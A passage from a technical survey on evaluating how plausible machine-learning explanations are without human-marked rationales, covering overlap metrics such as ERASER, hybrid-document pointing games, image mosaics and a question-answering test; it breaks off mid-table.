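# Evaluating the plausibility of model explanations without human-annotated rationales

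## What plausibility is and how human rationales measure it

An explanation of a machine-learning model's output is information given to a person about why the model produced that output. Neural networks that sort reviews, flag abusive posts or analyze reports of medical trials don't provide this information with their outputs, and research on explainable AI develops methods to supply it. "Explanation" can mean either the method or the information it produces. Plausibility concerns the information, since that is what people see.

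*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on the evaluation of explanations, distinguishes five forms of explanation. Feature attributions and free-text explanations matter most for models that process language. A feature attribution scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) for its importance to the output, and is usually shown as a heat map. A free-text explanation is a justification in sentences, which the model writes along with its answer or another model writes afterwards. The highest-scored words in a feature attribution form a rationale if they alone are presented as the reason for a prediction. People can also produce rationales by marking the words that justify a label. Researchers call these gold rationales when they use them as the reference answer.

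### Plausible and faithful are different things

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, gave the definitions that much later work adopted. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output. At the time, many papers tested one of the two without naming it or conflated the two. Terminology also varied, with some authors calling plausibility "persuasiveness".

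An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a developer who attaches a text generator to a finished classifier and trains the generator on justifications that people wrote. It learns to produce sentences that people find reasonable, but nothing in its training ties those sentences to the classifier's computation. In their second example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that a convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. The same concern applies to large language models that explain decisions in fluent prose. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) grants that such models are good at producing reasons, but denies that good reasons are evidence of what produced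 the decision. People, too, can give convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes someone has secretly altered.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) presents two heat maps for one positive film review. One highlights the words a reader would expect, and the other highlights words that have no bearing on the verdict. Both may be faithful, because a model can come to rely on an irrelevant word that happened to occur mostly in positive reviews. A reader will find the second heat map odd, but a developer should be glad of it because it exposes the accidental cue. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) treats exposing such cues as a strong use for faithful highlighting. The second heat map would still correctly get a low plausibility score, because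 the score measures only readers' reactions.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness as well as its plausibility, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation. Similarly, Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when a heat map looks wrong, the viewer cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model failed. People's judgements therefore measure plausibility, as do the reference answers that people supply.

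### Scoring an explanation by overlap

The standard way to measure plausibility comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label. The texts range from sentence pairs of about 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) to full medical trial articles of nearly 4,800 tokens. In the film reviews, annotators marked phrases that show whether the reviewer liked the film. In the trial reports, they marked passages that state whether a treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. To score a model, the evaluator runs it on the same texts and measures how much the words its explanation singles out overlap with the words people marked.

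A small example shows the arithmetic. The sentence is "The film is a truly wonderful surprise from start to finish" and its label is positive. Annotators mark three words, "truly wonderful surprise". The model's explanation marks four, "wonderful surprise from start". Two words coincide. With *H* for the set of words that people marked and *M* for the set that the explanation marked:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|M|} = \frac{2}{4} = 0.50$$

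$$\text{recall} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H|} = \frac{2}{3} \approx 0.67$$

$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \approx 0.57$$

$$\text{intersection over union} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|} = \frac{2}{5} = 0.40$$

Precision is the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, and recall is the share of the words people marked that are also in the explanation. Token F1 combines the two and is low when either is low. Intersection over union, which DeYoung and colleagues borrowed from computer vision, divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either the explanation or the human rationale.

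The benchmark counts a span from the model as a match if its intersection over union (IoU) with some human span exceeds 0.5, and computes an F1 score (IOU F1) from the matches. The example, at 0.40, is not a match, although its token F1 is 0.57. For a single pair of spans, F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so a match requires a token F1 above two thirds. A system whose spans regularly fall just below that threshold will score very low on IOU F1 but moderately well on token F1. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) write that the weaknesses of these scores include the fixed threshold and a disregard for meaning and degrees of importance. If the explanation highlights one of two phrases that make the same point and the annotator marked the other, the overlap is zero.

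A feature attribution scores every word, so the evaluator must also decide how many words count as marked. In the example, if "start" has the lowest score of the four words and the evaluator keeps only the top three, precision rises to 0.67 and token F1 also rises, though the explanation has not changed. A common rule keeps a fixed percentage of the words. In their tests of faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues instead kept as many words as annotators had marked on average in the dataset, a number that can't be calculated without human annotations.

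AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids the need to choose a single cut-off. The evaluator lowers the cut-off step by step from the highest-scored word to the lowest, records precision and recall at each step, and takes the area under the resulting curve. AUPRC measures how consistently the explanation ranks the words that people marked above the words that they did not. Its values cannot be compared directly across datasets, and they mean little without the AUPRC of random scores on the same dataset. When DeYoung and colleagues assigned words random scores, these gave an AUPRC of 0.014 on the trial reports, where annotators had marked little more than 1% of the text, and 0.594 on CoS-E, a set of short commonsense questions. Attention weights (the numbers a network uses to weigh its input words against one another) reached only 0.606 on CoS-E.

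All of these scores depend on how annotators marked the text. Gold rationales are usually sufficient to justify the label, but they may not include every passage that would justify it. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for exhaustive marking on part of the film reviews, annotators marked 19% of the text, compared with 7% in the ordinary validation reviews. In the trial reports, the share rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. An explanation loses precision when it picks out a valid reason that the annotator didn't mark. The annotation instructions also affect scores. In e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, annotators who judged that the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second could highlight words only in the second sentence. An explanation that points to the first sentence in such a case scores badly because of this rule.

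The benchmark's results show why a good overlap score should not be treated as a measure of faithfulness. Besides attention weights, DeYoung and colleagues tested LIME, which deletes words at random, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple model to those changes. On film reviews, attention agreed better with annotators (AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but deleting LIME's top-ranked words reduced the model's confidence more than deleting attention's (0.187 against 0.129). LIME did better on this deletion test in all seven datasets, while attention had the higher AUPRC in five. In those five, choosing the more plausible method would have meant choosing the one that did worse on the deletion test.

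Muscato and colleagues report that research on explainable hate-speech detection still commonly follows this procedure. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for comparing feature attributions, measures plausibility with IOU F1, token F1 and AUPRC on three datasets that have human rationales. Across the wider field, Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics they found into 41 groups. The largest group, with 119 references, compares explanations with ones known in advance to be correct, either from annotators or from how the dataset was built.

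### Why gold rationales are often missing

Muscato and colleagues say they chose their datasets partly because word-level rationales are scarce for subjective tasks. Cost is one reason. DeYoung and colleagues paid two fluent English speakers $8.50 an hour to mark 200 film reviews, at about five minutes a review, which is fairly cheap. Crowd workers who marked Wikipedia passages took 21 minutes on average for a task that paid $1.50, or a little over $4 an hour, a rate the researchers said was lower than they had intended. The trial reports needed people with medical training. Four of them marked 125 articles, at 31 minutes and $13 per article. That is about 65 hours of professional time for a test set that would be small for the field. Each article had only one annotator, so there is no way to tell from the data how far another expert would have agreed.

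Cost does not always rule out collecting rationales. DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier work which found that, for at least some tasks, annotators who are already choosing a label can mark their reasons with little extra effort. Anyone commissioning new labels should probably ask for rationales at the same time. This doesn't help with existing labels such as star ratings that customers gave years ago, because there is no annotator to go back to.

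Human rationales would have another problem even if marking them cost nothing. In their paper on *UNIREX*, a method for training models to produce rationales, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) point out that annotators justify the correct label, while an explanation of the model has to account for the label the model predicted. These labels differ whenever the model is wrong. Nobody can fix this in advance, because annotators work before anyone knows what a given model will predict.

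This can happen with "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", a sentence that the model in Dhaini and colleagues' demonstration misclassified. Annotators who label it negative would presumably mark "how not to make a movie". A model that takes it for praise may well have relied on "masterpiece". An explanation that highlights that word would strike most people as a convincing account of the mistake, but it would have no overlap with the gold rationale. An explanation that highlighted "how not to make a movie" would score perfectly but make no sense as a reason for the prediction.

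Chan and colleagues found a real case of this. They showed five annotators 50 sentences from a sentiment dataset, each with the words that a method had highlighted, and asked them to guess whether the model had predicted positive or negative. In a separate study, annotators also saw the prediction and rated from 1 to 5 how well the highlighted words fitted it. One method, A2R+P, had been trained to imitate gold rationales and scored high on both AUPRC and token F1. Annotators guessed its predictions correctly only 41% of the time, which is worse than chance, and rated the fit at 2.97. The best method in the study scored 84% and 3.96. Chan and colleagues attribute A2R+P's poor results to its often predicting the wrong label while its highlights still resembled the gold rationale for the right one. The sample was small and the annotators agreed only weakly with one another, so small differences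 in this study carry no weight, but a gap of more than 40 percentage points does.

The mismatch distorts an evaluation more when the model errs more often. DeYoung and colleagues' classifier for film reviews reached an F1 of 0.97, so the mismatch affects few of those texts. On the trial reports their classifier reached only 0.43, so for a large share of the articles the gold rationale and the explanation were about different labels. Chan and colleagues argue that this noise does little harm in their training method, which pushes the model's prediction and its rationale towards the correct answer together. That argument does not apply to evaluating a finished model. An evaluator can remove the mismatch by testing only correct predictions, but this also excludes the errors, which people most want explained. Reporting results for correct and incorrect predictions separately is better.

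### Doing without rationales, and doing without people

An evaluator who has no gold rationales may still be able to ask people to judge explanations. Rating a finished explanation from 1 to 5 is faster and takes less expertise than marking every relevant word in a long document. A test can also run without anyone looking at an explanation and still depend on human work, if people supplied the labels used to derive its reference answer. Whether rationales are available is therefore a separate question from whether people are available, and both affect which substitute an evaluator can use.

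When a dataset has labels but no rationales, the evaluator can derive a target from the labels. One way is to join sentences from documents with different labels into a single text and check whether the explanation for a label points to the sentences from documents with that label. This doesn't require anyone to mark words or read the explanations.

Other evaluations still rely on human judgments but don't ask people to mark rationales. The study by Chan and colleagues, for example, uses ratings and guesses. Because the annotators respond to the model's actual prediction, these judgments also avoid the mismatch between the correct and predicted labels. However, people have to look at the explanations from every new model or method, whereas a gold rationale can be reused.

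Using a large language model as the judge removes that recurring cost. The evaluator asks the model to rate the explanations as a person would, and must check separately whether its ratings match people's.

Fewer metrics are available for free-text explanations. Overlap scores cannot be applied to them because their sentences do not occur in the input, and DeYoung and colleagues left out the free-text explanations that came with two of their datasets. Dembinsky and colleagues found documented use on such explanations for only two of their 41 groups of automatic metrics, although they thought that others could be adapted. In practice, evaluation relies mostly on ratings by people or by a language model.

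Plausibility is defined by how people react to an explanation, so the automatic substitutes, which involve no such reaction, can only estimate it. Overlap with gold rationales is also a proxy, although this is often overlooked. Muscato and colleagues, for example, describe plausibility as the alignment between a model's rationales and human ones, which replaces Jacovi and Goldberg's definition with the usual way of measuring it. Annotators mark the words they would point to themselves, before they have seen any explanation. Their choices are good evidence of what they would accept from a model, but people can be persuaded by reasons they would not have given, and they differ in the reasons they give. A2R+P scored well on overlap but did poorly with readers. A substitute validated only against gold rationales could therefore reproduce them closely and have the same error.

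## Tests built from document labels

Many text datasets label only whole documents, such as a star rating for a review or a topic for a forum post. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) derived a reference answer from such labels. They cut labelled documents into sentences and joined sentences from different documents into what they call a hybrid document. Since they knew where each sentence came from, they knew which parts of the hybrid document should support which label.

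Poerner and colleagues avoided human marks partly because of their cost and partly because they thought a good explanation should reflect what the classifier relies on, even where people would overlook it. For example, in a collection of newsgroup posts, the surname "Kolstad" occurs 13 times, 11 of them in posts about electronics, so a classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic. An explanation method highlighted the name, but the human annotator had not marked it. Poerner and colleagues therefore meant the test to compare explanations with the model. Using it to measure plausibility also assumes that readers would look for the reasons in sentences from documents with the predicted label.

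### Building the test

The evaluator needs a trained classifier, labelled documents that were not used in training, and an explanation method that scores every word. The steps are:

1. Split the test documents into sentences and record, for each sentence, the label of its document.
2. Shuffle all the sentences and join them ten at a time.
3. Run the classifier on each joined text.
4. Discard the text if none of its sentences comes from a document with the predicted label.
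5. Run the explanation method for the predicted label and find the word with the highest score.
6. Count a hit if that word comes from a document with the predicted label.

In symbols, let *X* be the joined text, *f*(*X*) the label that the classifier predicts for it, and φ the explanation method. Write rmax(*X*, φ) for the position of the highest-scored word, and *y*(*X*, *t*) for the label of the document that supplied the word at position *t*. Then:

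$$\text{hit}(\phi, X) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y(X, \text{rmax}(X, \phi)) = f(X) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A method's score is its number of hits divided by the number of texts left after step 4. Poerner and colleagues call it pointing game accuracy, after a test from computer vision that checks whether the highest-scored point of an image lies on the right object. The hit rule depends on their assumption that, "on average", the most relevant input for a label lies in a fragment from a document with that label.

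Suppose a joined text contains three sentences: "The soup arrived cold" from a negative review, and "We will be back next week" and "Parking is behind the building" from positive ones. If the classifier predicts positive, an explanation method gets a hit when its highest-scoring word comes from a positive review. "Back" therefore counts as a hit and "cold" doesn't. "Parking" also counts, although a reader wouldn't accept it as a reason for a positive verdict.

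A joined text has no correct label of its own, so the classifier's prediction determines the reference answer. If the classifier had predicted negative in the example, the target would have been the sentence about the soup. This avoids the mismatch between correct and predicted labels that affects gold rationales.

### The 2018 experiments

Poerner and colleagues ran the test on two datasets. The first was 20 newsgroups, a set of 18,846 forum posts on 20 topics, from which they removed headers, footers and quoted text. The second was a set of 206,338 Yelp reviews of Pennsylvania businesses. They treated one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and dropped reviews with three. On each dataset they trained five networks: a GRU and an LSTM, which read a text word by word; a convolutional network (CNN), which scans it for short phrases; and two "quasi-recurrent" networks, which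 combine these designs. The classifiers were 95–97% accurate on Yelp and 71–74% accurate on newsgroups. After some joined texts were discarded, the test had about 7,550 from Yelp and 3,022 to 3,230 from newsgroups.

The best method overall was LIMSSE, introduced in the same paper. It's a variant of LIME that runs the classifier on short substrings of the text, up to six words long, instead of deleting words at random. When fitted to the classifier's numerical score for the label, it achieved 0.91–0.94 on Yelp and 0.83–0.89 on newsgroups. LRP and DeepLIFT, which pass the output score back through the network layer by layer, came close, with 0.84–0.94 on Yelp and 0.78–0.89 on newsgroups. The researchers recommended all three methods for tasks of this kind. LIMSSE's result deserves some caution because the same people designed the method and the test, and because short substrings suit a test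 in which the evidence is always local. None of the five networks is a transformer, the design behind current language models, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest, but the problems with interpreting the scores remain the same.

### Correcting for chance

A method that picks a word at random also gets hits. Its expected score is the average share of words that come from documents with the predicted label, which an evaluator can compute from the joined texts. For the GRU, Poerner and colleagues measured a chance level of 0.69 on Yelp and 0.20 on newsgroups.

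Yelp has only two labels, but its figure is above 0.5 because a classifier tends to predict the label that supplied most of the text. If both labels were equally common, the sentences equally long and the classifier always predicted the majority label, ten sentences would give a chance level of about 0.62. The Yelp figure is higher still, probably because one label supplied more of the sentences. On newsgroups, with 20 topics, the predicted label typically covers about two sentences in ten.

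Raw scores from the two datasets therefore cannot be compared directly. A standard correction expresses the score as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between annotators. A corrected score of 1 means a hit on every text, 0 means chance and a negative value means worse than chance. For LIMSSE on the GRU, the calculation is:

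$$\text{Yelp: } \frac{0.94 - 0.69}{1 - 0.69} \approx 0.81 \qquad \text{newsgroups: } \frac{0.85 - 0.20}{1 - 0.20} \approx 0.81$$

The raw scores differ by nine points, but the method did equally well on both datasets relative to chance. The table shows corrected scores for other methods that Poerner and colleagues tested on the GRU.

| Method | Yelp, raw | Yelp, corrected | Newsgroups, raw | Newsgroups, corrected |
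|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Omitting seven words at a time | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Omitting one word at a time | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.61 | −0.26 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Random word | 0.69 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The method that omits one word at a time and records the change in the classifier's score has almost the same raw score on newsgroups and Yelp, but its corrected score is good on newsgroups and weak on Yelp. The correction never changes the ranking of methods tested on the same texts with the same classifier, so it matters only for comparisons across datasets or classifiers.

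Gradient methods measure how much the classifier's output would change if a word's numerical representation changed slightly. Using only the size of that change, the researchers got 0.61 on Yelp with the classifier's score for the label and 0.57 with its probability. With about 7,550 texts, the sampling error is around half a percentage point, so both results are far below the chance level of 0.69. Poerner and colleagues attribute these low scores to the missing sign, because the size of a gradient is the same whether a word counts for the label or against it. A version that keeps the sign scored 0.88 and 0.92, which supports their explanation.

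A missing sign explains a score near chance better than one well below chance, because to score that low a method has to score words from the other label higher. One possible reason is saturation. Once a network has plenty of evidence for "positive", another word of praise changes its output little, while a complaint still changes it a lot. Integrated gradients, a variant designed to correct for saturation, scored 0.71 on the same texts with the same unsigned measure, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

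Like gradients, methods that omit words or replace them with blanks scored below chance on the Yelp CNN. Chance was 0.66, and both methods scored 0.61 with one word at a time and 0.59 with three. Such methods can miss important words when a text has more evidence than they remove at once, because the remaining evidence keeps the prediction from changing. Joined texts with several positive sentences are likely to have this redundancy.

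The choice of which output to explain can matter as much as the choice of method. On the Yelp CNN, the signed gradient scored 0.86 when explaining the label's raw score and 0.95 when explaining its probability. The probability also reflects evidence against the competing label, and Poerner and colleagues think training does little to make a two-label classifier separate that from evidence for the label itself. They suspect that LRP and DeepLIFT did relatively badly on three of the Yelp networks because both explain the raw score. Evaluators using a two-label classifier should probably test both outputs before blaming a method for a low score.

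### Where the assumption fails

Poerner and colleagues concede that a sentence doesn't always support the label of its document. A positive review may contain negative sentences and "will almost certainly contain neutral fragments". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) similarly note in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* that many Amazon reviews list both pros and cons.

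These exceptions cause errors in both directions. A method gets credit for highlighting irrelevant words in a neutral sentence from a positive review, as with "Parking" above. It loses credit for highlighting praise in a one-star review ("the desserts were lovely, at least"), even when it picks exactly the words that a reader would choose. A perfect explanation method would therefore score below 1, but the test doesn't estimate how far below, so the corrected 0.81 for LIMSSE can't be read as 81% of the attainable score.

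Poerner and colleagues accept that this makes absolute scores unreliable, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid. That requires the errors to affect all methods about equally. The argument is reasonable for the 33-point gap between LIMSSE and gradient size on the Yelp GRU, but weak for the one-point gap between LRP and DeepLIFT on the same texts, which could appear or reverse if one method were slightly more likely to pick words from neutral sentences. An evaluator can roughly gauge the problem by reading a hundred random sentences and counting how many support their document's label. A person has to do this, but it takes far less time than marking rationales.

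The hit rule also ignores every score except the highest, so an explanation gets full credit if its top word is good, even when it also highlights dozens of irrelevant ones. This is a serious omission for plausibility, because readers see the whole heat map. Poerner and colleagues show a joined review for which LRP and LIMSSE both got a hit, although LRP's heat map looked "cleaner", with its scores concentrated on fewer words.

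### Joined texts are unusual inputs

One joined text from the Yelp experiment includes "Your day is done", "The price is unbelievable!" and "The pork shoulder was THAT tender". Each sentence is grammatical, which Poerner and colleagues see as an advantage over tests that break the syntax by deleting words. But the text as a whole makes no sense, and its sentences lose the context that would settle their meaning, such as whether an unbelievable price is a compliment or a complaint.

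The classifier wasn't trained on such texts. The share discarded in step 4 gives some idea of how well it handles them, but only when there are many labels. On newsgroups, Poerner and colleagues discarded 14–20% of the texts because the network predicted a topic that no sentence came from. If the topics are equally common, ten random sentences cover about 40% of the 20 topics on average, so about 60% of the texts would be discarded if the classifier guessed at random. On Yelp, the researchers discarded fewer than 0.1%, but this is almost no evidence of how good the classifier is, because with two labels a text can fail the check only if all ten sentences come from documents with the label the classifier didn't predict.

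If all ten sentences in a text have the predicted label, every method gets a hit, whichever word it picks. This is rare in a balanced dataset with two labels, but if four fifths of the sentences share a label, about one text in nine will contain only sentences with that label. These texts raise every score, including the chance level, so it's better to remove them.

### Question answering with added facts

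Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, applied the same idea to a model whose input is a set of facts. The model fills the blank in a sentence using facts about the people and things the sentence mentions. For each question, they added the facts from a different, randomly chosen question, after swapping in the names from the original one. For "Walt Disney himself was the original voice of [blank]", the added facts included "eBay is the largest marketplace in the Disney". The model then answered the question from the real and fake facts together. An explanation method got a hit if the fact it scored highest was real.

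Before using a set of fake facts, they checked whether the model could find the correct answer from those facts alone, and if it could, they drew another set. The 2018 test lacks this check. They also kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the mixed facts, which left 2,661 of 9,309. In these cases, at least some of the real facts must have contributed to the answer. The test therefore covers under a third of the questions and none of the model's mistakes.

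Removing one fact at a time and recording the change in the answer's score did best, with 0.97. LIME scored 0.85, and attention weights scored between 0.69 and 0.80 depending on the layer. Rescaled so that chance (0.55) is 0 and a perfect score is 1, these become 0.93, 0.67 and 0.31–0.56. The design may favour removal somewhat, because the check on the fake facts is itself a kind of removal test. Sydorova and colleagues report that a study with human annotators ranked the methods in the same order, but that study compared three methods, so two independent rankings would agree one time in six.

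Evaluators can also apply the check to joined documents by running the classifier on only the sentences with other labels and dropping the text if the predicted label stays the same. This removes cases where the prediction evidently didn't need the sentences that the test treats as its source.

### Detectors of machine-written text

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, applied the test to detecting machine-generated text, a task where people have little idea which words matter. They joined sentences from human-written and ChatGPT-written answers and had three detectors classify each joined text as human or machine. They compared LIME, SHAP and Anchor. SHAP estimates each word's average contribution across many combinations of words, while Anchor looks for a small set of words that is enough to determine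 the prediction. Because Anchor doesn't rank the words in its set, they gave it partial credit for the share that came from the right sentences.

On average, SHAP scored 0.692, Anchor 0.589 and LIME 0.546, compared with 0.565 for random scores. LIME was no better than chance, although participants in a separate user study rated its explanations the most useful of the three. Scores varied widely between detectors, as the table shows for SHAP.

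| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary documents | Chance | SHAP, raw | SHAP, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo | 0.99 | 0.635 | 0.812 | 0.48 |
| Solaiman | 0.92 | 0.484 | 0.631 | 0.28 |
| DetectGPT | 0.74 | 0.577 | 0.635 | 0.14 |

SHAP's raw scores for the second and third detectors are nearly identical, but its corrected score for Solaiman is twice as high. Corrected scores are lower for less accurate detectors. This may be because SHAP explains those detectors less well or because they respond less to the sentences the test treats as evidence, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes.

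The chance level for the Solaiman detector is only 0.484, although with two labels it should be above one half if predictions follow the label that supplied most of the text. The detector classified 92% of ordinary documents correctly, but its predictions here apparently had little to do with the mix of sentences. Schoenegger and colleagues note, in connection with another experiment, that replacing words at random makes a text look more human to these detectors, probably because it becomes less coherent. Joining unrelated sentences could have the same effect. The detector would then be responding to the incoherence of the whole text, which is not located in any sentence, so no explanation could correctly point to it.

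### Mosaics of labelled pictures

The counterpart for images replaces sentences with whole pictures. Arias-Duart, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues (2021), in *Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases*, arranged four pictures in a two-by-two grid. Two show the target class, for example cats, and two show other classes. The explanation method has to explain the target class, and the score, which they call Focus, is the share of positive relevance that falls on the two target pictures:

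$$\text{Focus} = \frac{R(\text{target picture 1}) + R(\text{target picture 2})}{R(\text{whole mosaic})}$$

Here *R* is the sum of all positive scores in a region. The assumption is the same as for text. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which builds on the mosaics, states that evidence for a class should be more prevalent in images labelled with that class.

The design has two advantages over the sentence version. The target pictures always fill half the mosaic, so the chance score is 0.5 for every dataset and classifier. The score also uses the whole heat map, whereas the pointing game uses only its peak. Arias-Duart and colleagues found that Grad-CAM, which builds a heat map from a network's late layers, scored between 0.79 and 0.97 across four datasets and three networks. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the image, scored between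 0.50 and 0.58.

They also checked the test itself. Some explanation methods follow edges and contrasts in the image, so they produce attractive heat maps even for a network with random weights. A useful test should expose this. Grad-CAM's mean Focus was 0.94 with a network trained to tell cats from dogs and 0.49 with a fully randomized network. In three other comparisons, randomizing only the top layer lowered the score to about 0.5. They also varied the layout and found higher scores when the two target pictures were next to each other, especially in the top row. This may be partly because relevance spills over from one picture to the next. After that, they randomized the layout of every mosaic.

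A low Focus score can result from the model rather than the explanation method. In mosaics of peacocks and iguanas, Grad-CAM put some of the relevance for "peacock" on the round shield on an iguana's jowl, which resembles the eye-spots on a peacock's feathers. If the network does use the shield as evidence of a peacock, an accurate heat map will score lower for showing this. In mosaics of classrooms and kindergartens, the network had trouble with a classroom that had no tables. Arias-Duart and colleagues also use the test to look for such biases, by finding pairs of classes with low scores and inspecting their mosaics.

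### Fixed segments and language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) brought these refinements back to text. Their Sequence Pointing Game, which they describe as a standardized version of the hybrid document test, joins fixed-length segments in random order. They build the texts only from test documents that the classifier labels correctly and most confidently. For each class in the text, they compute the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's segment, then average the shares.

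Fixed lengths stop long sentences from dominating, and documents that the classifier labels with high confidence are less likely to be neutral or mixed. But the selection makes the test easier than ordinary use because it leaves out unclear cases and the classifier's errors.

Their results for a standard BERT classifier (a transformer that reads a text and assigns a label) differ by task. On news topics, three methods scored 80 or more out of 100: DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, LIME, and a sampling version of SHAP's approach. On film reviews, the same three scored between 60 and 71. One would expect this gap if topical words run through a whole article while reviews mix praise with plot summary. Attention weights scored exactly 50 on every dataset. They don't change with the class being explained, so with two segments, the shares given to the two classes'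 segments add up to 100 and average 50.

Wang and colleagues developed the test to evaluate their own redesigned networks, whose built-in explanations scored 88 on news, 70 on film reviews and 78 on hate speech. They conclude that these explanations beat the alternatives in every case. However, the sampling method applied to the standard BERT scored 71 on film reviews, one point higher. Because the two scores come from different models, the difference could be due to the models as much as to the explanations.

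These experiments cover only models that assign labels, and Wang and colleagues leave other architectures to future work. Published uses of the test on large generative models are hard to find, but the procedure could be applied to them. If a model answers a classification prompt, an evaluator with access to its internals can compute attributions for the label it writes. An evaluator without access could ask the model to quote the sentence that best supports its label and check where the sentence came from. A capable model may detect that the text is a jumble and answer "mixed", so the prompt has to force a choice. For systems that answer questions from retrieved passages, adding passages from unrelated questions, as Sydorova and colleagues did with facts, would probably be more natural than shuffling sentences.

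### When to use the test and what to watch for

Poerner and colleagues designed the test for tasks in which short, self-contained words or phrases decide the label, and proposed a separate test based on grammar for tasks that depend on distant words. The first test suits topic classification best, and is acceptable for sentiment classification if most sentences in a document share its tone. It is unsuitable when the label belongs to the document as a whole, such as an essay's grade, or to the relation between two texts, such as whether one implies the other. Its suitability for detecting machine-written text is doubtful for the reasons above.

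A new test should normally follow the later designs, which use segments of equal length, two labels per text in equal amounts, and random order. These choices set chance at 0.5 and remove texts with only one label. Reporting both the hit rate for the top word and the share of positive attribution is useful because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. Where shuffling sentences destroys too much context, longer segments from fewer documents will help.

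Before comparing methods, the evaluator should check how the classifier behaves on the joined texts. If it predicts one label nearly every time, or if its predictions don't change when the proportions of the labels change, the sentences are not determining the output and the scores mean little. With many labels, a discard rate close to what guessing would produce suggests the same problem.

Two quick control runs can check the test itself. With a randomly weighted classifier, every method should score at chance. If any method doesn't, some feature of how the texts were constructed, such as the position or length of the segments, is revealing the answer. Scores that don't depend on the label, like attention weights, should also be at chance when the evaluator averages over both labels.

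A method that scores clearly below chance usually picks out evidence against the prediction. The first things to check are whether it keeps the sign of its scores and which output it explains. If every method scores low on one pair of labels but not on others, the cause is more likely the classifier or the data, and a person needs to read a few of the texts.

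## Tests built from answer locations, grammar and error labels

Some datasets mark specific words in a text, such as the answer to a question, the subject of a verb or the words a translator corrected. If a model's output should depend on the marked words, they can serve as the target for an explanation. The evaluator doesn't have to join unrelated sentences into a hybrid document and can usually leave the texts unchanged. The target is also narrower than in a hybrid document, where the pointing game counts any word from the right sentences as a hit.

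### Question answering as a yes-or-no task

SQuAD 2.0 is a dataset of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Some questions have no answer in their paragraph. For the others, the dataset gives the answer and its position. *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020) used these positions to test feature attributions. It had a model classify whether a paragraph contains the answer to a question, and treated the sentence containing the answer as the correct explanation for a "yes".

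In one paragraph, for example, the first sentence is about a Norman army invading the port of Dyrrachium in 1185, and the second is about the port later falling to the Byzantines again. For the question "When did the Normans attack Dyrrachium?", the target is the first sentence, and an explanation method gets a hit if it scores that sentence highest. The dataset also includes a question that the paragraph doesn't answer, "Who attacked Dyrrachium in the 11th century?"

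No new training is necessary. Let *f* be an existing question-answering model that receives a question *Q* and a paragraph *C*, and returns either a stretch of *C* or ∅, which stands for "no answer". The yes-or-no classifier *g* is then:

$$g(C) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } f(Q, C) = \varnothing \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The question stays fixed, so the explanation assigns scores only to the paragraph's words. Rychener and colleagues tested both a model of this kind and a classifier trained directly on the yes-or-no task.

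The test uses only paragraphs for which the model correctly predicted "yes". A paragraph without an answer has no answer sentence to use as the target, whatever the model predicts. If the paragraph does contain the answer but the model predicts "no", the answer sentence is evidence against the prediction. Using it as the target would bring back the mismatch between correct and predicted labels that affects gold rationales. The test therefore covers none of the model's errors and none of its "no" predictions.

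The target is the whole sentence because the answer alone is often a poor reason for thinking that the text answers the question. Rychener and colleagues give the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". Any reader can tell from "capital of France is" that the text answers the question, but only someone who already knows the answer can tell from "Paris". If the target were just the answer, an explanation that highlighted "capital of France is" would count as a miss.

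### The results of 2020

Most explanation methods score words, so the evaluator has to combine the scores within each sentence by adding them or taking the highest. The table shows how often each method found the target in SQuAD when Rychener and colleagues added the scores. LIME and SHAP work from altered copies of the text, and the number of samples is the number of copies.

| Method | Question-answering model | Yes-or-no classifier |
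|---|---|---|
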